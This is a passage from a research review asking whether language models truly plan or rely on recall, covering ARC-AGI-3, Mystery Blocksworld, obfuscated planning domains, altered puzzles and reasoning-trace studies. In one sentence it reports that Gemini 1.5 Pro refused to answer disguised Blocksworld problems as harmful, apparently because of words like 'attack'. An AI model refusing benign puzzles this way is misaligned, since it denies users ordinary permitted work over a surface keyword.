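A model that guessed among all the tools would get the 20 correct trials needed to pass about once in 5,000 attempts. If last week's tool were always wrong, a model that avoided it and guessed among the rest would pass about once in 20 attempts, which is why the random draw matters. A model that plans but gets only 70 per cent of the trials right would fail 27 per cent of the time, so a single failure does not show that a model cannot plan.

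In the first version, a score of 27 is no evidence for planning over lookup. In the dial version, a planner is more than a billion times as likely to score 27 as a model that looks up one sentence and guesses.

The biscuit needs its own trials, in which somebody takes the device away before you choose. The biscuit is then the best choice, so a model that always takes a tool gets all of these trials wrong. The remaining controls are easy to add. The dial problem has 972 versions, not counting names and last week's tool, and a short program can confirm that exactly one tool works in each. The question that checks understanding could be "Where would a vink turn a dial that starts at the leaf?"

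A model could still solve all 972 versions by counting the marks from where the dial will be to where it has to be and naming the tool with that number, without considering the other two. This does not fit the definition of online planning, though a person might well do the same, and I would hesitate to call it a failure to plan.

The experimenter could make the comparison unavoidable by letting the device open at every mark, putting bigger cakes at some marks than at others, and charging a different price for each tool. The model would then have no target mark to count back from. To find the best tool reliably, it would have to work out what each tool would yield, less its price, and a routine that did this would be comparing consequences.

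### Tests written from scratch

Some researchers have written new tests instead of altering old ones. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool for a job is missing. In one, you have to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens, using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a beach towel. The towel is the right answer, but the lid and the hat belong in a kitchen, so a model that goes by which words occur together should prefer them. Each problem has this kind of conflict between the object that works and those that fit the setting. The general design, however, comes from a 2023 study.

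In the second of their two experiments, people got 88 per cent right. GPT-4o got 81 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 75, rising to 86 and 81 when the prompt told them to evaluate every object first. Without that instruction, the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet got 47 and 51 per cent respectively. For example, GPT-3.5 never chose a wig for sweeping the floor, because it kept rejecting it as not a cleaning tool. All four models are now old.

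Two of the four objects in each problem are normally used with the missing tool and are always wrong, so a model could take a shortcut by ruling them out and guessing between the other two, which would score 50 per cent. A harder version offered nine objects, four associated with the tool and four irrelevant, so the same shortcut would score only 20 per cent. GPT-4o still scored 71 per cent on this version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65 per cent, so the shortcut cannot explain their results.

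Another problem is that no program can check the answers, so agreement among people has to replace a solver. The answer key lists a ruler as the best replacement for a kitchen knife when cutting a cucumber into cubes. In the first experiment 80 per cent of people agreed, but both GPT models tended to choose the peeler. As in ToolDex, the model can also see the job when it chooses.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a much more ambitious attempt to make a test unfamiliar. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

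*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to keep prior knowledge out of the games. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and green never means "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a name, because a name could hint at the goal. To check whether two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. Planning tests usually lack such a practical measure of new structure.

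The designers also wanted random play to win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated some luck in the first level. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the collection only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. The foundation bases its statement that people can solve all the games on this standard, so the statement does not mean that most people solve each one.

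Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If a person takes h actions on a level and the model takes a, then the model's score for that level is:

> (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A model has to try things out, but extra actions lower its score, so it can't do well by pressing keys until something works.

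Scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect in six months:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model selects, while the other preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

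The low scores in the spring and summer were partly due to the settings used to run the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. The July score therefore reflected how much of its earlier work the model could keep, as well as how well it could plan.

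The September result is hard to explain by task recall because GPT-6 Astra was playing games that the foundation had not published. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, which it used to track the game and plan its moves. A learned routine could still explain the result, but it would have to discover unknown rules and goals in games that the designers deliberately made unlike one another. But the score combines exploring, guessing the goal and working out a route, so it does not isolate planning, and a low score could come from trouble with any of the three.

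### What publication does to a new test

Gjerde and colleagues printed all 20 of their problems in an appendix and marked the intended answers. This is good scientific practice, but it means the problems were new only to models whose training data ended before the paper appeared.

The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of its games along with a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them without planning, by replaying moves recorded from people. For this reason, the foundation excludes scores on these public games from its official leaderboard.

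People who build software around a model can pass on what they know about a test, even if the model has never seen it. Researchers who had studied three of the public games wrote instructions and tools for Claude Opus 4.6, and the foundation then tried these on other public games that the researchers had not seen. With this help, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but stayed at 0 in another. The strategies evidently suited only some games, so a high average on familiar games would have overstated how well the model would do on new ones.

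By July, Zeng and colleagues had reached about 99 per cent on the public games with a system called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The best verified score on the hidden games was then 7.8 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol without Schema. The difference can't all be attributed to exposure, because the two scores came from different systems and the public games are easier by design. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. The paper, *Schema* (2026), used only the 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use.

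Hiding the name of a published test helps only a little. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) removed the benchmark's name and the games' codes before giving the public games to models. It still warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the games, might recognize a game from its appearance or from how it responds to a key press.

The usual defence is to keep some of the test private. Besides its 25 public games, ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the two private sets separate because testing a commercial model means sending the games to a company's servers, with a small risk that they leak. ARC Prize (2026) argues that the hidden games prevent models from solving the test by memorization.

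Keeping games private seems to ensure that those individual games are new to a model, but the earlier ARC tests had private puzzles too. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer very new. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the solutions by computer, train on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

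A scientific drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't examine them. A reader who wants to know whether a simple routine can solve a hidden game has to trust the organizers' checks.

Generating new problems for each run protects a test against stored answers as long as the supply of problems is large. It does not protect against learned routines, because all the problems share one set of rules. The experimenter can publish the whole dial test, including the program that draws the problems, because each run uses new names and pairings and there is no fixed list of answers to leak. But anyone can then use the program to produce training problems, and with only 972 versions, a model could be trained on all of them in an afternoon.

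Test designers have to keep inventing new rules so that models can't rely on routines they have already learned. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio for this purpose and is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. A psychologist with a smaller budget could write a new planning test after a model's training has ended and run it once on several models, with all the controls, before publishing it. The next generation of models would need a different test, since they may have read the published one.

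## How do models do when familiar planning tasks are disguised or altered?

In 1998, long before anyone gave planning tasks to language models, the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, included tasks with changed names. Drew McDermott added them to check that the programs used only the rules they were given. Ordinary planning programs pass this check easily, because they search through the possible actions and ignore what the names mean. Early language models failed it almost completely, but the best model in the most thorough recent study solved only about 6 per cent fewer tasks when the names were changed.

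### Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied McDermott's idea to Blocksworld. In their Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "on the table" becomes "planet" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The rule that you can pick up a block only if, among other things, it is on the table and your hand is empty becomes a rule that you can attack an object only if, among other things, "planet" is true of it and "harmony" holds. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words.

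The test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of them in plain form, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the test with newer models, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers.

| Problems solved out of 600 | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
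|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no example in the prompt | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, one example with reasoning | 214 | 54 | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 376 | 5 | |
| o1-preview, no example | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Valmeekam and colleagues took GPT-4's sharp drop in performance as strong evidence that its successes on the plain version came from matching patterns, because a model that reasons should still succeed when the names change. A program generated the problems, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized their plans. On this reading, it pieced together plans from similar ones in its training data. PlanBench, a paper by the same researchers, also reports that GPT-4 did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions. This fits the same reading, because a planner that makes occasional mistakes should do better on those problems.

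However, the collapse is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. When the prompt included a key for translating the misleading words back into Blocksworld terms, GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. It should have solved about 35 per cent if it could translate the problem, produce a plan as it did for the plain version and translate the plan back. GPT-4 evidently had trouble carrying out these steps in a row, which would lower its score on the disguised version whether it had solved the plain version by recall or by planning.

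The misleading words also had effects unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems as harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack". Of 50 people who tried a plain Blocksworld problem, 39 solved it, but the study reports no human results for the disguised version, so it doesn't show how much the new words would hinder people.

A model's errors can be more informative than its score. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports on a language model trained on planning problems with the original names and then tested on a disguised Blocksworld. It solved none of the disguised problems, and it tended to write actions from the original Blocksworld, which the prompt did not offer. The model had apparently linked the disguised problem to the familiar one, since a planner that was only confused by the new names might mix them up but would have no reason to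 use the old ones.

By 2024, models no longer failed completely on the disguised version. With the misleading words, o1-preview solved 53 per cent of the problems. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new set of random strings in case the model had been exposed to the old version. The score fell to 37 per cent, but the new prompts also used formal notation instead of English, so the strings alone may not explain the drop. Given 100 plain Blocksworld problems that had no solution, the same model wrote complete plans for 54. A model that keeps track of the blocks should detect that no plan works, but one that follows a pattern could still write one.

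### Eight domains with and without their names

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first posted their results in November 2025 and later added newer Gemini models. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems in each, or 360 in total. Many are far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

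Each model received the rules and the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation. The prompt also contained solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and could not run code. The validation program VAL then checked its plan. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

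| Model or program | Solved, plain | Solved, obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more plain problems than the best conventional planning program, and only three fewer when every name was a random string. The comparison with the program favors the model in one respect, since each program had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory on a single processor core, while the models ran on large clusters of chips. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between a model's scores on plain and renamed problems. GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes when the names were replaced, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one in seventeen.

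Models could not have produced these results by recalling the specific tasks, because the problems were new and some of the valid plans ran to hundreds of steps. But a model could have used knowledge of the domain from its training, including methods for solving problems in it.

### Did recognizing the domain help?

Replacing names with random strings leaves a problem's structure intact, so a model may still recognize the domain from that structure. To check for this, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces on the obfuscated problems. The model consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing things around a grid, but never identified the other four.

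The table groups the domains accordingly, with 45 problems in each:

| Domain | What the plan has to do | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 30 | 34 |
| **All recognized domains** | | **104** | **97** |
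| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | Gather spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 45 | 44 |
| **All unrecognized domains** | | **141** | **134** |

Each group had a net loss of seven problems, which is 7 per cent of the plain score for the recognized domains and 5 per cent for the others.

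The unrecognized domains provide the more useful evidence. If Gemini had relied on familiar names, or on knowing which domain it was in, to find stored knowledge, it should have done much worse without them, but it kept 95 per cent of its score. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini does more than recall domains, and the results for these four domains support that conclusion.

The results on the recognized domains are harder to interpret. The small loss could mean that stored knowledge of Blocksworld and Sokoban contributed little even on the plain problems. It could also mean that this knowledge contributed a lot, and that Gemini could still use it on the obfuscated problems because it recognized the domain. The equal losses in the two groups therefore don't show that recognition was useless.

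The domains also differ in difficulty. On plain problems, Gemini solved 89 of 90 in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban. A disguise may do little harm on problems a model finds easy, even if it would badly hurt the same model on harder ones. Testing the effect of recognition properly would require recognized and unrecognized domains that are equally hard.

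Net counts don't show which problems changed. Transport gained four problems and the other seven domains lost 18 between them, so at least 22 results changed as the total fell from 245 to 231. If renaming had no real effect, each changed problem would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 losses and 4 gains would occur about once in 230 times. But 57 losses and 43 gains would produce the same totals, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Without the result for each problem, you can't tell how strong the evidence is that renaming caused even the small overall drop.

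Reasoning traces also don't reliably show whether a model recognized a task. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which also studies Gemini, notes that Google's public interface shows only summaries of the model's reasoning. Gemini may have recognized Miconic without the summary mentioning it.

Only the Gemini models showed an even split between the groups. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 50 solved problems to 12 (a 76 per cent loss), while in the other four it fell from 107 to 81 (24 per cent). GPT-5 lost 41 per cent in the recognized domains and 17 per cent in the others. Both models may have depended more on names in well-known domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, as we would expect if they were relying on recall. But DeepSeek-R1 had also solved less than half as many plain problems in the recognized domains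 as in the others, so those domains may have been harder for it already and left less room for extra difficulty. Nobody has reported whether either model recognized the domains.

### Meaningful names also help reasoning

Even a clear drop in performance after renaming may not mean that a model was relying on recall, because unfamiliar words can also cause planning mistakes. A reader can picture a block that is "on the table", but when told that "xq7 holds of k2", has to look up what xq7 means at every step.

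The renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues shows how much words can matter when the problem itself stays the same. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of renaming:

| Names replaced | Problems solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| A quarter | 25 |
| Half | 19 |
| Three quarters | 15 |
| All | 16 |

The model attempted every problem, so refusals do not explain the fall. The figures are rough because there were so few problems, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. Their design rules out a change in the difficulty of the underlying problem as the cause. But the original words could have helped the model either by making the rules easier to follow or by reminding it of Blocksworld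 plans in its training data. Replacing the words removes both kinds of help, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar effect on a task where models are much less likely to be relying on stored solutions. They generated random logical formulas and asked models to pick the correct negation from four options. On the most complex formulas, OpenAI's o1 got 75 per cent right when the parts were represented by single letters and 62 per cent when they were represented by random 20-character strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 62 per cent, though Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 82. In their reasoning, models sometimes shortened the strings to single letters, which gives them another chance to make copying errors. Each string probably also splits into several tokens, which makes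 it harder to reproduce. The same problems could affect an obfuscated planning task.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the obfuscated problems than on the plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of its 14 net losses could therefore have occurred because it ran out of tokens.

An experimenter could estimate how much of a drop is due to recall by inventing a domain after a model's training has ended, with sensible names and new rules. The model would be tested on this domain before and after it was obfuscated. If obfuscation lowered the model's score by 25 points on the invented domain and 27 on equally difficult Blocksworld problems, recall of Blocksworld would account for only about two of the 27 points. None of these studies includes such a control.

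### New problems, familiar routines

A model can also score highly on new, obfuscated problems by following a learned routine, and many planning domains have a simple routine that solves every problem in the domain.

Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often describe taking every stack apart before building the goal, even when part of a tower was already in place. The study accepted any valid plan, so the extra moves did not count against the model. Spanner problems can be solved with a simple routine of picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. GPT-5 and the two newest Gemini models solved all 45 plain Spanner problems, while LAMA, a widely used planning program, solved only 15. The models' higher scores may reflect how well the routine suits Spanner more than how well the models search.

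Very long plans can be misleading for the same reason. The longest valid plan in the study, written by GPT-5, had 1,729 steps and solved a Miconic problem, in which a lift carries passengers. Carrying passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. The largest problems had up to 470 passengers, so this routine could need as many as 1,880 actions. A model could therefore write a plan of about 1,729 steps by repeating one short procedure without a mistake, which requires impressive accuracy but little choice.

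Comparing a model's plans with the shortest possible ones ought to expose a wasteful routine. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* did this with Gemini 3 Pro, using problems in which the model had to dig certain target blocks out of their towers and stack them. In the basic version no tower held more than one target, and the target at the bottom of the new stack could stay where it was. The length of the shortest plan is then

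> C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

where T is the set of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target after the bottom one takes two actions to move. Three targets with no blocks, four blocks and two blocks on top of them need 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions.

A shortest plan is weak evidence of planning here, because anyone who uncovers each target in turn and then stacks them will use exactly the number of actions given by the formula, without considering any alternative. The researchers then put two targets in each tower, so that the order of digging mattered. Gemini still solved about 58 per cent of the problems, but the share it solved in the fewest moves fell from 21 to 10 per cent, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The researchers take this to mean that the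 model had learned an efficient strategy for independent towers and fell back on a cruder one when they were no longer independent.

They also went beyond changing names and disguised each Blocksworld problem as a graph, a network of points and arrows. The table became a "root node", the hand became a "transfer node" and unstacking a block became detaching a point from its parent. Gemini could still find shortest plans in this form, though it began to fail intermittently at about 90 target blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. The model therefore probably did not depend on the words or the physical picture of blocks on a table. But a routine for clearing branches would work just as well in the graph, and the researchers admit they cannot rule out that the model was repeating a fixed pattern.

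### Altered riddles and logic puzzles

The best-known experiments with conflict variants use riddles and logic puzzles instead of planning tasks. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make it trivial. They called the altered versions "unpuzzles".

One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the usual proof uses the remainders when you divide each number by three. The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and everyone ends up maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered the unpuzzle correctly, but by reworking the proof about remainders, without noticing that the chameleons could pair off.

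Malek and colleagues also had models retell 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic, and checked the results. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. If a model does better on the retold version, its trouble with the unpuzzle comes at least partly from the resemblance to the original. The scores on these 64 were:

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with a new story |
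|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new story. On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, o1 gave a wrong solution that was nearly identical to the original puzzle's. These results are good evidence that memory of the original puzzles interfered. But memory does not explain every error, since o1 still failed 41 per cent of the retold problems, which were supposed to be obvious.

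*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar results for 149 altered versions of familiar puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 60 per cent and GPT-4o 30 per cent. There were 48 puzzles that only o3 solved and three that only GPT-4o solved. The paper attributes the gap to o3's longer reasoning, but the two models also differ in age and training.

No published study appears to have repeated the unpuzzles with the models of 2026. The closest is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, and the answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85 per cent on the riddles and 51 per cent on the altered versions. A hundred adults did better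 on the altered versions, averaging 81 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on the riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model knew the riddles by showing it the first 40 per cent of the text and asking it to continue. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is the most direct evidence of recall in any of these studies, because differences in general ability would not produce it. A more capable model should do better on both versions.

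However, the researchers left extended reasoning off for all nine models, so these results don't show that the same models would fail with it on. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room to notice a changed word. The question "How is this possible?" may also have misled the models by suggesting that there was something to explain. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles and averaged 91 per cent over both kinds.

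*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found the same kind of error in probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. When the researchers altered the problem so that the contestant should stay with the first choice, several models still recommended switching. When they changed the story of other classic problems but kept the mathematics, scores fell by more than 20 per cent on average. Some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the new story, as Gemini did with Sokoban.

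### Sliding puzzles without code

A model that can run code may solve a planning problem by writing a search program, and the result then mostly measures programming. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) ruled this out. It tested four models on 50 random versions of the 8-puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. The puzzle is famous, but it has 181,440 solvable starting positions, so a model is unlikely to have stored a solution to the one it gets.

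GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent of the puzzles when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method. The score rose to 68 per cent when the model could continue from its last valid position up to three times and was told its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Most failures came from moves that were impossible on the actual board, which suggests that the models lost track of the tiles.

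Schepanowski and Ling then listed the allowed moves at every turn and asked only for the best one. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. The researchers consider this a failure of planning, and it may be, but each prompt included only the current board and the previous move. A model could not see which positions it had visited three or four turns earlier, which made loops hard to avoid.

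The best models no longer fail in these ways. In October 2026, *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling) tested seven models on a larger 4-by-4 puzzle. Each model had to write out the whole solution in one response, without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board in all three attempts, including boards that needed 60 moves. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84 per cent of the main set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56 per cent.

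Some boards had up to three blocked cells in the middle that no tile could enter. This changes a rule of the familiar puzzle, so the usual method of filling it in row by row may no longer work. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 87 per cent on open boards to 78 per cent with three blocked cells, while the three best models still solved every board. Those three must have adapted to the new layout, so they are less likely to have been following a fixed routine for the ordinary puzzle.

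Cheng and Ling chose only boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. In this respect the boards were easier than random ones, since many sliding puzzles require moving a tile away from its place first. A model could make a lot of progress on these boards by preferring moves that bring tiles closer to their places.

The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the models often didn't find it. On boards that needed 10 to 40 moves, Astra found a shortest solution in 27 per cent of attempts, Fable 5 in 24 per cent and Opus 5.5 in 10 per cent. On boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra's solutions averaged about 126 moves, more than twice as many as necessary. A model that compared whole solutions and kept the best would have avoided many of these extra moves, but a planner that stopped at the first solution it found would not. The extra moves could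 therefore come from a flexible routine or from real but limited planning, and the move lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

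## Can planning be told from recall by looking at how the model reaches its answer?

Besides looking at the moves a model chooses, researchers can measure how much it writes before it answers, see which problems it gets wrong, read its reasoning trace, and examine the activity inside the network. Internal activity can give the strongest evidence, because researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes too.

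### Effort, errors and changed rules

The three routes to a right answer predict different behaviour:

| Sign | Task recall | Learned routine | Online planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort as solutions get longer | Grows only because there is more to write out | Grows with the number of moves | Grows with the number of alternatives to consider |
| Where errors fall | Where the task differs from the familiar version | Where the routine does not fit | Where there are many alternatives, or their results are far off |
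| A rule changes midway | The model carries on with the stored answer | The model carries on unless the routine covers the change | The model changes course if the old route no longer works |

Exhaustive search can take far more computation than following a routine. If each position offers b moves and the solution takes d moves, the search may have to consider bᵈ sequences, while following a routine takes about d decisions. With two options at each of ten steps, that is up to 1,024 sequences compared with about 10 decisions.

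*SokoBench* (2026) measured effort by how much models wrote when solving a simple form of Sokoban, in which the whole puzzle is a corridor. For all three models, the amount rose almost in a straight line as the corridor got longer, whereas an earlier study had found that models write less once problems pass a certain difficulty, which is not what you would expect from a planner. But a corridor offers hardly any choices, so b is close to 1, and the amount would rise in a straight line whether a model was searching or following a routine. A test that kept the solution the same length and added side passages would be more informative, because a planner would have more to consider.

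A long trace can also mean that a model is stuck. Some models in *SokoBench* repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. A short trace does not rule out planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* offers two explanations for the near-optimal plans it found. The model may simulate a search procedure in its reasoning text, or it may represent the problem internally as a kind of map and find a route on it, which would take much less text.

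Errors are more revealing when researchers can separate the skills a problem requires. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models from three families 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Some asked whether an action was possible or what it would change. Others asked which situations could ever be reached, or which facts must become true on every route to the goal. The researchers then looked for the statistical model that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers, and settled on one with two abilities:

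> P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 per cent chance on the first part and 20 per cent on the second gets 18 per cent of such questions right.

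Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance at judging single actions and their results, but hardly improved performance at working out which situations can be reached. On questions about reachable situations, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57 per cent by reasoning alone and 70 per cent when the prompt contained a complete list of those situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35 per cent, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly.

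These errors occur where search is hard, as expected from a planner that can look only a short way ahead. A routine that updates the situation one step at a time would also produce them. The training text may also contribute, since it probably contains many more examples of what an action does than of everything a sequence of actions could reach. The largest models in the study had 27 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently.

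No published study appears to have changed a rule while a model was partway through its solution, though this would be easy to do. An experimenter could use the Blocksworld problem in which yellow sits on orange, red sits on blue and orange has to go on red, with a green block added on the table. After the model unstacks yellow, the experimenter would announce that the table can take no more blocks. A model reciting the original plan would still try to put yellow on the table. A model that uses any free block might choose red, which needs to be clear for orange. A planner would choose green, but so would a model following a routine of keeping blocks off the tower it is about to build.

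### What a reasoning trace can show

A reasoning trace can show that a model has recognized a disguised task. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B Blocksworld problems disguised with 15 different sets of substitute names. When the names were random strings, the model identified the task as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and wrote only about 2,000 tokens. When the names were misleading words such as "attack", its successful solutions usually took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Only the random strings led the model to mention Blocksworld, even though they look like the more thorough disguise. The researchers concluded that some version of the task disguised this way was probably in the model's training data.

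A trace can also show alternatives that the model tried and dropped, but the model may not have based its choice on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. They chose it partly because chess and Go are so common in training data. They collected 9,696 traces from 14 models and had GPT-5 turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it.

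They then compared two ways of choosing from such a tree. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent can then reduce it to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, whatever the opponent does. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, while one who looks only at the immediate result picks A.

The second rule predicted the moves better for every model that Chen and colleagues could analyse. Where the two rules disagreed, only the second rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the rule that used the whole tree was right on 512. These figures depend on a simple formula for the value of a position, but when the researchers deleted selected paragraphs from the traces, the results again suggested that the choice depended mainly on the first step. The rule that uses the whole tree is better at predicting the moves of people, who by an earlier estimate look four to six moves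 ahead in this game.

The models compared the immediate results of several moves, which is online planning one step deep. But the passages that looked most like planning, which followed a move, a reply and an answer to the reply, had little influence on the move the models chose. The study could not include the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

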